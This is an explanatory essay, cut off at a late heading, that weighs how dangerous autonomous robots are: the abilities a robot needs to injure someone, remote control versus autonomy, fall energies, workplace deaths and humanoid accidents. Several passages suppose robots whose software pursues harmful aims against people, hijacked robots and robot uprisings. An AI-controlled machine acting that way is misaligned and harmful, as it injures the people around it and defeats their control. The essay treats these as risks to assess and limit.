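# What Autonomous Robots Would Need to Harm People, and What Limits Them

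## What a robot must be able to do before it can hurt someone

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves without a person steering each action. Examples include self-navigating vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis, warehouse carts, some drones and some humanoids, which are robots with two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. People disagree widely about how dangerous these machines are. In *Robot Apocalypse*, the cartoonist Randall Munroe draws on an early job with robots at NASA to predict that a robot uprising would end quickly because the robots would break down or get stuck against walls. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, describes hijacked robots and vehicles crippling the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach.

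Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people picturing different machines and different ways of getting hurt. It helps to break the harm into steps.

### The chain of abilities

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, describe a robot's operation as a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into commands, and motors carry the commands out. New measurements then feed the next decision. To injure a person who is trying to avoid injury, a robot has to keep that loop running through five kinds of work:

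- Sensing: it must detect the person and tell them apart from everything else in the room. Munroe imagines escaped laboratory robots attacking a paper towel dispenser.
- Navigation: it must estimate where it is and where the person is (roboticists call this localisation) and choose a route between the two.
- Movement: it must cover that route, including any doors, thresholds and stairs, faster than the person leaves.
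- Physical force: on arrival it must push, strike or squeeze hard enough to injure.
- Continuation: its battery or fuel must last through all of this, and so must its communication link if it depends on one.

A robot that lacks any one of the abilities it needs to hurt someone cannot do so, however good its other abilities are. For example, an ordinary robot vacuum with a good camera, an accurate map of the ground floor and a full battery still cannot reach a person sitting halfway up a staircase, because it cannot climb. It would not reach them from the top either, because it detects the edge of the staircase and backs away, which was one of the first abilities robot vacuums gained (Android Authority, 2025).

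Robots do gain abilities they once lacked, such as climbing stairs, but their other limits remain. *I just watched a robot vacuum actually climb stairs* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes a prototype with two retractable wheeled legs that climbed a flight of stairs, cleaned it and came back down in about three minutes at a Berlin trade fair in September 2026. The manufacturer had set no release date. Even this machine would pose little threat to a person on the stairs, who would have ample time to stand up and could probably push it back down.

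Probability makes the same point with numbers. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a robot has to find a person, plan a route, travel it and deliver an injury, and that it succeeds at each step 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Each step looks fairly reliable, but the whole attempt fails more often than it works. If engineers perfect one of the four steps, the chance that the attempt succeeds rises to 51%. If a locked door cuts one step's chance of success to 10%, the overall chance drops to about 5%. A countermeasure is anything that removes or weakens an ability the robot needs, and even a cheap one can therefore lower the overall chance by more than a lot of engineering on the other steps can raise it.

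Multiplying like this is only valid when success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next, which is often untrue of real robots. Dirt on a lens impairs both sensing and navigation, and a nearly flat battery slows the legs and weakens the arms. When failures share causes like these, a robot that has passed the early steps will probably pass the later ones too, and the overall success rate is higher than 41%. It could be as high as 80% if all four steps failed on the same attempts. Success at one step can also make failure at another more likely. For example, high speed helps a robot catch someone but blurs its camera image and drains its battery. If the four kinds of failure never coincided, the overall rate would be as low as 20%, so the success rates of the individual steps aren't enough to determine it.

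When a robot fails, it is also hard to tell from its behavior which step went wrong. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been bad, or the movement may have come too late.

Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of success. A robot with a 41% chance per attempt has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, and the same holds for three robots trying once each. This is one reason people can be much more pessimistic about large numbers of robots than about a single one. But extra attempts help only when failures are due to chance. The ordinary robot vacuum can't climb stairs however many times it tries, and adding identical vacuums doesn't change that.

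### Four routes to harm

How much of the chain a robot needs depends on how the harm comes about.

A robot can often hurt someone by accident without most of these abilities, because the person has walked into its reach without suspecting anything. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, separates accidental threats from deliberate attacks on robots and deliberate attacks through them. He expects accidental threats to be the most frequent, since robots will have more inexperienced or careless users than attackers. Accidents can also happen without a collision, in ways that no force limit would prevent. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, give the examples of a household robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaves a blanket on a space heater.

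Sinha and colleagues also have a category called misalignment, in which a robot's behaviour violates people's values even though its user asked for nothing harmful. Most such cases fit under accidents. The exception, a robot whose own software came to pursue a harmful aim persistently against people who resisted, would need the full chain.

A robot needs fewer abilities to hurt someone when its owner is misusing it, because the owner can help with steps it can't do alone. Someone who wants to hurt a member of their household can carry the robot upstairs, open doors for it and keep it charged. Sinha and colleagues describe misuse ranging from users curious whether the robot will follow a mildly unsafe request to people who set out to cause targeted damage.

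A hijacked robot takes commands from a person or software that has no authority over it. Vermeer and colleagues compare it to an insider threat because it is already inside the home or workplace. The hijacker is still limited by what the robot can do. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and conclude that general-purpose robots carry more risk than specialised ones.

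Designers of purpose-built weapons set out to supply every capability a robot needs to hurt someone. In their paper, Vermeer and colleagues exclude robots that a hostile state builds for war. Evidence about such robots is best kept separate from evidence about household robots, since neither a drone's battlefield record nor a household robot's clumsiness shows what the other machine can do.

### Autonomous action and remote control

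In many impressive demonstrations, a human operator steers the robot by remote control, using their own sight and judgement in place of the robot's sensing and navigation. A success therefore shows that the robot can move well enough and is strong enough for the task, but it is very little evidence that the robot could do the task autonomously.

The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) distinguishes three types of control: pre-programmed, where the robot follows fixed instructions, as most dancing robots do; autonomous; and teleoperated, or remote-controlled. The NESS concludes that walking has to be automatic or pre-programmed because a distant operator cannot make the moment-to-moment corrections that balance requires. A humanoid may therefore combine types of control, walking on stage by itself and then moving its arms under someone else's direction.

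Audiences often cannot tell whether a robot is acting on its own. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an account of a year spent inside a robotics laboratory, describes a speaker who asked a humanoid for a hug and got one, while an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled its every movement out of the audience's sight. At a robot race, a humanoid crossed the finish line to applause with two engineers supporting the frame that would catch it if it fell and two more steering. In December 2025, one of Tesla's Optimus humanoids fell over backwards while handing out water bottles at the company's Autonomy Visualized event in Miami, which added to questions about how autonomous the robot was (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

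Some displays of robot autonomy are genuine. Autonomous and remote-controlled robots ran the same course in the Beijing humanoid half-marathon of April 2026, and organisers multiplied the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). A remote-controlled robot finished first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, according to DoNews' *扔掉遥控器，是具身智能的终极关卡* (2026), a Chinese column on remote control in robot contests. The weighting raised its time to about 58 minutes, so the title went to an autonomous robot that had finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, only about 4% slower than the remote-controlled robot's unweighted time. Both robots came from the company Honor.

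At the 2025 race, according to DoNews, nearly every robot had a person running behind it with a controller, and only six of 20 teams finished. In 2026, about 40% of the robots navigated by themselves. Later that year, 23 of the 30 competitive events at the second World Humanoid Robot Games required full autonomy.

These contests still gave the robots a lot of help. For the Games, teams mapped the arena in three dimensions in advance, and the robots located themselves by matching laser measurements to the map. The obstacle races still allowed remote control because they were harder. Nobody in a race hides from the robots or shuts doors to keep them out. I think the half-marathon is strong evidence for the movement link, moderate evidence for navigation on a prepared route, and almost no evidence for finding a person who doesn't want to be found.

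Autonomy also comes in degrees. Gao and colleagues define it by how much a robot depends on human help to carry out a task, recover from failure and keep operating. Waymo's driverless taxis are in the middle of that range. They drive themselves, but according to Just Tech, the company's chief safety officer told the US Senate that remote workers step in when a car meets a situation it cannot resolve.

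### Bodies and their weak links

A robot's body largely determines which links are strong. The table gives a rough guide to the main types.

| Body | Strongest link | Weakest link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed arm | Force: large factory arms move heavy loads quickly | Movement: the base cannot leave its spot, so stepping out of reach is enough |
| Wheeled or tracked vehicle | Continuation, and in a car also force: it carries weight efficiently and stands stably | Movement across stairs, barriers and narrow gaps |
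| Legged robot, usually four-legged | Movement on stairs and rough ground | Force: without an arm it has little to grip or strike with |
| Humanoid | Movement and handling in spaces built for people | Balance and battery life |
| Small aircraft | Movement: it flies over walls, stairs and rough ground | Continuation: flights are short, and it has little weight of its own |

Some machines are exceptions to these generalisations. In a video described in explain xkcd's *1955*, a four-legged robot with an added arm opens a door and holds it for a second robot, so doors, one of the obstacles Munroe relied on, don't stop every robot. Munroe also argued that cars without drivers would have no way to tell where they were going. That is still true of many cars, but not of robotaxis. Battery life has improved less. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) puts it at about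 90 minutes to five hours for current humanoids.

For the force link, a useful first measure is kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it is moving. It equals half the mass times the speed squared:

E = ½mv²

A moving robot's kinetic energy in joules is half its mass in kilograms times the square of its speed in metres per second. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the energy, while doubling the mass only doubles it. The robot that won the half-marathon covered 21,097.5 metres in 3,026 seconds, an average of about 7 metres per second. If we assume it weighed 50 kilograms, it carried ½ × 50 × 7² ≈ 1,200 joules. At a slow walk of 1 metre per second, the same robot carries 25 joules. A 4-kilogram vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second carries about 0.2 joules.

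Kinetic energy is an incomplete measure of danger because a slow, powerful arm can crush a hand against a table with very little of it. Safety engineers therefore also limit the force and pressure of contact.

### Four views of the danger

Munroe argues that robots are easy to escape or stop. He looks at existing machines one by one, identifies something each would need to hurt people but lacks, and concludes that people would mostly get away. He makes a partial exception for military drones, which he thinks would be dangerous until they ran out of fuel and missiles.

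Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose companies built the Roomba and the PackBot, thinks the main danger is a robot's weight and energy, especially in full-size walking humanoids, which may fall on someone. A robot can fall on people without being able to find or chase them, so this danger remains even if Munroe is right that robots are bad at pursuit.

Vermeer and colleagues argue that hijacked general-purpose robots could cause large-scale harm. Their worst cases assume robots that are highly mobile and capable of dexterous manipulation, the ability to handle varied objects with fine control as human hands do. They also assume enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Much of their case therefore depends on what future robots will be able to do and how many of them one attacker could control at once.

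The fourth view is that small flying robots are already dangerous enough to hurt someone, because they avoid the stairs, doors and balance problems that limit ground robots and can carry a weapon to make up for their lack of weight.

People who hold these views disagree partly about whether robots can find and recognise people who are avoiding them, reach those people and keep going, and injure or overpower someone who fights back. The rest of the disagreement is about prevention. A closed door or a speed limit works well against a malfunctioning robot, but an owner can open the door, and a hijacker may be able to remove a speed limit that exists only in software.

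## The view that robots are easy to escape or stop

Munroe wrote *Robot Apocalypse* for a reader who had asked how long humanity would last if robots turned on it. He supposes that every existing machine starts attacking people at once, using only the technology it already has. He argues that the robots would fail even with a reason to attack, so his case doesn't depend on the common view that robots are harmless because they have no such reason.

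He is asking only whether humanity would survive, though, so an attack could kill a great many people and still count as a failure by his standard.

### Munroe's machines, one by one

- Laboratory robots would crash into the closed door and fall over. Those that got through would have to cross the rubber threshold. They lack movement, and the ones that end up fighting a paper towel dispenser also lack sensing.
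- Phones are already close to their owners, but the worst physical attack Munroe can think of is vibrating off a table onto someone's toes. They lack force.
- Parked cars have plenty of force but lack sensing. They would have to accelerate blindly, and there are many more trees and telephone poles to hit than people.
- Moving cars would mainly endanger their occupants. Munroe thinks a car's computer might control the throttle and disable the power steering, but the driver could still turn the wheel, which has a mechanical link to the road wheels, and pull the parking brake.
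- Factory arms lack movement, because they are bolted to the floor.
- Combat-sport robots, built to wreck each other in an arena, can't climb. Munroe suggests sitting on the kitchen counter and letting the sink overflow.
- Bomb-disposal and riot-control robots are few, and most sit in boxes or storage lockers that they can't leave. Munroe thinks a couple of firefighters could subdue any armed prototypes in seconds, though he doesn't explain how.
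- Military drones can find, reach and kill people until their fuel and missiles run out. They lack continuation, and many would never get out of their hangars.

Movement is the missing ability in about half of these cases, so the argument leans heavily on doors, steps and bolts.

Munroe makes one large exception, for nuclear weapons. People have to turn the keys, but they act on information that computers carry and display, and some people would obey a false order. Robots wouldn't have to find or reach anyone, because the deceived humans would do the physical work. Munroe offers the reassurance that nuclear explosions also produce electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics, so machines trying to take over would endanger themselves. But that risk would deter only machines that try to survive, and his original scenario of blind attack doesn't require that they do.

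### Ten million cars

Munroe estimates how many American cars are moving at a typical moment. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and a moving car averages about 30 miles per hour:

3,000,000,000,000 miles ÷ 30 miles per hour = 100,000,000,000 hours of driving a year.

A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing by that gives about 11 million cars in motion, which Munroe rounds to ten million.

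At any moment, only a small share of the cars Americans own are being driven. A car that covers 12,000 miles a year at 30 miles per hour is moving for 400 hours, less than 5% of the time, so about 20 such cars are parked for each one on the road. The number of machines that could take part in an attack is therefore the number in existence multiplied by the share that are switched on, powered and in a position to reach someone. Without some estimate of that share, forecasts of how many robots people will own are of little use for judging the danger.

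The share could be much higher for household robots than for cars. Munroe treats parked cars as useless in an uprising because they need drivers, but a household robot needs no driver and charges inside an occupied home when idle. Munroe's figure of ten million is also an average over day and night, and someone could plan an attack for rush hour, when more cars are on the road.

Munroe's argument is also weakest for moving cars, because their occupants are already inside and the car doesn't have to find or reach them. He expects many casualties here, but not enough to decide the outcome.

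### Cutting off the power

*How can we stop robots rising up against the human race?*, a short answer to a reader's question in BBC Science Focus, also points to robots' need to recharge. Batteries have improved far less than computers, so people could probably defeat a robot army by controlling its access to charging points.

This is a good argument that robots could not sustain a long campaign, but it is much weaker for a single attack, which may be over in minutes. It also assumes that the people who control the electricity know something is wrong. The owner of a hijacked robot will keep charging it every night until it does something suspicious.

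In 2006, a reader commenting on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* doubted that a mobile robot's batteries could last more than seven or eight hours. Another replied that humans need fuel too, and that our supply lines may be easier to disrupt. The first answered that food is more varied than battery power and takes up less space for the same energy, so a backpack of bagels would keep him going for a very long time. He seems right about one person in hiding, but the point about supply lines is stronger for a city.

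BBC Science Focus also argues that an uprising would need machines more intelligent, self-aware, self-sufficient and malevolent than humans. That may be true of an uprising the robots start themselves, but a hijacked robot needs neither self-awareness nor malice, because the hijacker intends the harm.

Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* recommends closing the door and waiting for the robot to crash. The essay was prompted by the falls and failures at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, and it cites computer scientist Jaron Lanier's point that computers have become much more powerful without becoming much more reliable. Waiting works if the crash permanently disables the robot, but many machines restart after a crash.

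### A roboticist's survival guide

Daniel H. Wilson published *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* in 2005, the year he finished his doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. The book is humorous but draws on real engineering. "All the information is real, but it's meant to be fun," he told Gerson (2005), who was writing for the university.

Much of the advice about hiding depends on how sensors work. *If Robots Ever Get Too Smart, He'll Know How to Stop Them*, a New York Times article (Dean, 2006), reports that Wilson recommends smearing yourself with mud to disguise your heat signature. A thermal camera picks out a person by the contrast between warm skin and cooler surroundings, and mud reduces that contrast until it warms up. Mud does nothing against an ordinary camera in daylight. Schneier quotes other tips, including heading for busy, noisy places, where a robot has more to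 sort through, and putting rocks in your shoes to change your stride. The rocks might stop a robot from recognising who you are, but it could still detect that you are a person, which is enough for a robot that attacks indiscriminately.

Wilson advises anyone fighting a humanoid robot hand to hand to attack its cameras. He still called this his top tip years later, telling The World (2014) that sensors are a robot's most delicate part and that damaging them gives a person time to run. The advice is sound, but a person has to be within the robot's reach to follow it.

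The tips about movement have aged better. Publishers Weekly's review, *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* (2005), quotes Wilson's advice to make for water, because most robots sink in water or mud and fall through ice. "Escape at right angles", a tip quoted by Brady (2005), in *Man against the machine*, probably rests on the physics of turning. The tightest turn a runner can make without skidding has a radius of

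r = v² / (μg),

where v is speed, μ measures how well the feet grip the ground and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With a grip of 0.7, a robot running at 11 metres per second needs a radius of about 18 metres, while a person jogging at 4 metres per second needs a little over 2. The robot can brake before the turn, but then it loses much of its advantage in speed.

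Other tips are outdated or were never serious. Wilson suggested using an unusual accent or background noise to defeat speech recognition, which was vulnerable to both in 2005 but is much less so now. His warning to be suspicious if a smart house suggests testing the microwave with your head was a joke. In *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) praises Wilson's analysis of sensor weaknesses but calls the resulting advice "of unknown value".

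Wilson told Dean that "all the advice is where researchers are working very hard". If so, the book lists the problems that roboticists in 2005 most wanted to solve, and we should expect its tips to fail one after another. Even then, he didn't think people could beat every robot, and he advised against fighting a swarm of small ones because losing one makes no difference to the rest.

### Which premises have weakened

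The view that robots are easy to stop is based on four assumptions: the robots are the ones we have now, no human helps them, they have few or no weapons, and they don't adapt when something goes wrong.

Robots have improved since Munroe wrote about "the ones we have now" in the early 2010s, most clearly at getting through doors. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a control program called DoorMan entirely in simulation, on doors that varied in size, stiffness, colour and lighting. They then ran it on a real humanoid robot with an ordinary colour camera. The robot got through real doors it had never seen 83% of the time. Experienced operators controlling the same robot with a virtual-reality headset succeeded 80% of the time, and beginners 60%.

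The test conditions made the task easier in some ways. The robot started one metre from the door, roughly facing it, and the doors had levers or push bars. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a dissertation on similar tasks, reports that DoorMan ran on a desktop workstation, not on the robot. It gives the average time per door as 15.4 seconds, long enough for a person walking briskly to cover about 25 metres. Locks are harder. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, describe a robot that took about five times as long as a human to unlock a door with a key, with no evidence that it could manage a different lock. So a closed door now delays the best humanoids rather than stopping them, though a locked one is still close to the obstacle Munroe had in mind.

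Robotaxis have also weakened the argument that people in a car can easily stop it. Understanding AI (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis operate in 11 cities, and a passenger in the back seat would have trouble reaching the steering wheel or the parking brake.

The assumption that no human helps the robots was always the weakest, and Munroe seems to agree. In the hover text of a February 2018 comic, reproduced by explain xkcd, he advises being nervous about "the people with the resources to build them" instead of the robots. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls it. If he is right, remote control removes many of the failures that Munroe's argument relies on.

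Munroe includes armed drones but expects them to run out of missiles. This assumes that nobody reloads the drones, so his argument about weapons also depends on robots having no human help.

Robots used to have almost no ability to adapt, but they have improved. Rivière and Denain report that software from Skild AI adjusts to jammed motors and missing limbs while the robot is operating. According to Understanding AI, Skild also says a newer model can learn a task lasting up to ten minutes from one video. Neither result tests whether a robot can cope with a person who keeps thinking of new obstacles.

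### Homes are harder than demonstrations

Defenders of this view can best reply that robots do much worse outside demonstrations. Quanta Magazine asked two leading roboticists whether their flagship humanoids could handle any set of stairs or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, didn't think the problem was totally solved.

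Most learned controllers set the position of a robot's limbs without directly controlling how hard the limbs push. When a stiff, heavy arm touches something, a small error in position can produce a large unwanted force. One common remedy is to move slowly, which is part of why Atlas can do gymnastic tumbles but handles car parts very slowly.

*15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a setting arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. Public contests are harder to fake, but they can still test a narrow range of abilities. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot ran 100 metres in under nine seconds, faster than any human has. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) notes that the track was predictable and the finish line didn't move.

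Robots have had more modest results on messier tasks. The company Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Hardware also limits how long robots can work. Understanding AI reports that the Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down.

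These figures are better evidence that robots are easy to escape than that they are harmless. A household robot that succeeds 56% of the time is a poor product, but the same success rate would be alarming in an attack. However, success rates should be lower against a person who runs away or fights back than they are with towels.

Robots' slowness helps defenders more. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than humans at the tasks they assess. They argue that this matters little commercially because a robot can work while its owner is out, but it matters a great deal in a chase. At that ratio, a barricade that takes a human pursuer ten seconds to clear would hold a robot for 30 to 100 seconds.

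This view is weakest for machines that only have to drive or fly. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation reached commercial use before manipulation because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass. A vehicle can also be off by that much and still run someone over. Robots' clumsiness therefore protects a person on a street much less than a person behind a locked door.

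## The view that a robot's weight and energy are the main danger

Clumsiness in a robot helps people escape from it, but also endangers anyone standing next to it. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. The essay is mostly about robot hands, and the advice comes in a short section on walking. Replying to a reader, Brooks says he was much too close to a Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, when it fell over a few years ago, and hasn't dared go near a walking one since.

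Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument because his company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. Investors have asked him why it makes them when humanoids are supposedly about to replace them. But his argument rests on physics that anyone can check.

### Why a falling humanoid hits hard

Human legs are springy. The tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next, so people need little active control to stay upright. Today's humanoids are stiff, and most have actively controlled stability, meaning their balance depends on powered motion. Sensors in the soles measure how the feet press on the ground. When the robot starts to tip, its motors drive the legs hard to regain balance.

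If the correction keeps the robot upright, the legs get rid of the extra energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, the legs leave the ground still carrying that energy and hit whatever is in the way.

Another reader asked why the robot couldn't cut power to its motors once it sensed a fall. Brooks answered that the limbs are already moving fast by then, and compared them to a falling axe. Cutting the power can also cause a fall, because a humanoid needs powered motors to stay upright. Brooks considers wheeled robots inherently safer for this reason.

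He doesn't explain how he arrived at three metres, but the figure is sensible. If a 1.8-metre robot falls without bending, its head lands 1.8 metres from its feet, and outstretched arms could add about half a metre. A stumbling step before the fall would account for most of the rest.

### What happens when a robot gets bigger

Brooks, like many people, has stood next to a half-size humanoid and felt safe, but he thinks this experience misleads people about full-size ones. Multiplying every length of a robot by a factor s multiplies its volume, and therefore its mass, by s³. A robot 50% larger in every direction is 3.4 times as heavy, and one twice as large is eight times as heavy.

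Brooks concludes that doubling a robot's size also means eight times the energy. That is right if its parts move at the same speed as before, because kinetic energy is proportional to mass. It is too low for a fall. The energy that gravity gives a falling body is

E = mgh,

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the distance its centre of mass drops. Doubling every dimension multiplies the mass by eight and the drop by two:

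8m × g × 2h = 16mgh.

The larger robot falls further, so it also lands about 1.4 times as fast.

Real humanoids differ in size by less than this, but the effect is still large. Suppose a 42-kilogram humanoid has its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor. A 90-kilogram copy would be about 29% larger in every direction, which puts its centre of mass at 0.9 metres. Their fall energies are

42 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 290 joules

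90 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 790 joules.

A robot 29% taller therefore falls with about 2.8 times the energy. Both figures are slightly too high, because a fallen robot's centre of mass is still perhaps ten centimetres above the floor. They also leave out any energy the motors have put into the limbs.

The same 90-kilogram robot walking at 1 metre per second has 45 joules of kinetic energy, about 6% of its fall energy. Making a humanoid walk slowly therefore softens collisions a lot but barely affects how hard it falls.

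The head is the fastest part of a toppling robot. If the robot is L metres tall and falls like a stiff, uniform pole pivoting at its feet, its head reaches the floor at

v = √(3gL).

If a robot 1.8 metres tall topples over, its head reaches the floor at about 7.3 metres per second, roughly the average speed of the robot that won the Beijing half-marathon. The head would hit a standing adult earlier in the fall, when it was moving more slowly, but it would hit a toddler sitting on the floor at close to full speed. How badly either would be hurt depends on the part of the body hit, the hardness of the robot and the area of contact.

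Brooks thinks a robot's weight could grow even faster with size than the cube law for mass suggests. A leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only with the square of its length, so a larger robot needs proportionally thicker legs, which add more weight. Engineers can offset some of this extra weight with lighter materials.

### Deaths at work

Factory robots have a much longer record than humanoids. The first known robot-related death in the United States was in 1979, when an arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker. The robot kept working, and nobody found the victim for another 30 minutes. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), the most careful count of such deaths, reports this case. Layne works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that researches workplace safety.

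The official census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided". He then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year.

- Running machinery caught or crushed 25 of the workers. Objects or equipment struck another five.
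- Six died in transportation incidents, four of them as pedestrians. The other five deaths fell into various categories.
- In 34 cases the robot was stationary. Only seven robots were mobile.
- In 32 cases the description says that the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power.
- At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the description says what kind, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

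This is strong evidence that a robot can kill without intent or skill. The workers walked up to the machines, often because they had to fix something that had stopped working, so the machines did not need to travel to reach them.

CDC (1985) describes an early death in which the back of a moving robot trapped a worker against a fixed pole. This death gives less support to the emphasis on weight and speed, because a robot can crush someone without being heavy or fast. The workers, including the robot's operator, didn't seem to have recognised the pole as a hazard. The barrier around the robot was probably better at keeping people from wandering in than at stopping someone who meant to enter.

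The number of deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Layne notes that annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000 over nearly the same period. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, although worldwide installations are only a rough guide to installations in American factories.

Layne thinks he missed some deaths, because some descriptions were too brief and his list left out words such as "manipulator". An earlier NIOSH count, reported in Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is more than Layne found, in fewer years. The two counts must have used different definitions of "robot". CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* says a standard classification of robot injuries would help, and that investigators in Washington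 State still look for cases by keyword. Even the higher count comes to fewer than three deaths a year.

Deaths are also a small part of the harm. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator, recommends collision avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet, and a focus on finger amputations once contact has happened. Amputating a finger can take far less energy than a falling humanoid has.

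These figures are of little use for judging the danger from humanoids. Layne believes most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots, and a fixed arm can't fall on someone as a humanoid can.

### Humanoids and spectators

Most of the humanoid accidents that made the news in 2025 and 2026 happened at shows in China. In the best documented one, on 12 November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten trip. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to *湖北一5岁女童看表演被机器人踢掉4颗门牙* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. By August 2026 she had had five rounds of laser treatment for the scar.

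The museum accepts that human error caused the accident. A museum official said the operator misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake with the controls during a training session. According to the same newspaper's follow-up, the girl's family reached a settlement with the parties involved later that month, and the company running the show identified the robot as a Unitree. The robot's autonomy had little to do with the accident, since a person was operating it.

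*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊's report on the Xiangyang case, describes two more accidents. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path at a shopping plaza in Chengdu and knocked over and bruised an elderly spectator in the front row. The magazine gives no cause. The other accident happened in June and became much better known.

On 1 June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid in a clown wig was performing martial arts moves at a Children's Day event in a botanical garden in Urumqi when its spinning kick caught a boy in the stomach. The video shows the contact and the boy doubling over, but the other details come from what people said afterwards. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, describes the routine as pre-programmed and reports that the organisers said the boy had no serious injury and didn't need to stay in hospital.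 The boy's parents said that staff were steering the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster's RT en Español.

Both accounts could be true, because an operator can start a programmed kick with a button. The robot did not select the boy as a target in either account. Most likely, he was standing where the kick would land, with no barrier to keep him back.

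*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that the G1, one of the smaller humanoids, weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and has joints that produce over 100 newton metres of torque. A joint that kept up 100 newton metres while the leg swung through one radian, about 57 degrees, would put 100 joules into the kick. The whole robot walking at 1 metre per second has only 16 joules of kinetic energy. Real motors lose torque as they speed up, so 100 joules is a high estimate, but a small humanoid can still do more harm by swinging a leg than by walking into someone.

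I think these accidents support Brooks's general point, that a robot needs neither skill nor intent to hurt people, better than his particular one. None of the people in these cases was hurt by a falling robot, and the kick in Urumqi came from a humanoid of a size that people find reassuring. But the lack of injuries from falls is weak evidence that falls are safe, because few people have yet spent much time near full-size walking humanoids.

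The accident in September 2026 is much less certain. Organiser's *Humanoid robot's attack-like moves spark safety concerns in China* (2026) says that a robot "appeared to" kick an engineer during a test and knock the remote control away, though its headline calls the moves "attack-like". ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and says it "seemed to have a malfunction". Both reports are based on a viral video, and neither establishes a cause or an injury. The robot was supposed to be copying human movements, so the kick may have been one of them. The video does suggest that whoever holds the controls should stand out of the robot's reach.

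### The Figure AI lawsuit

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that he warned executives that Figure's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company fired him in September, days after his most direct complaints. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

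Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It calls his allegations falsehoods and says it will discredit them in court.

Filing a lawsuit doesn't show which side is right. If Gruendel's claims about the robots' strength are true, their powered limbs are a danger that better balance would not remove. Force measurements from the company's own tests would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

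### The manufacturers' reply

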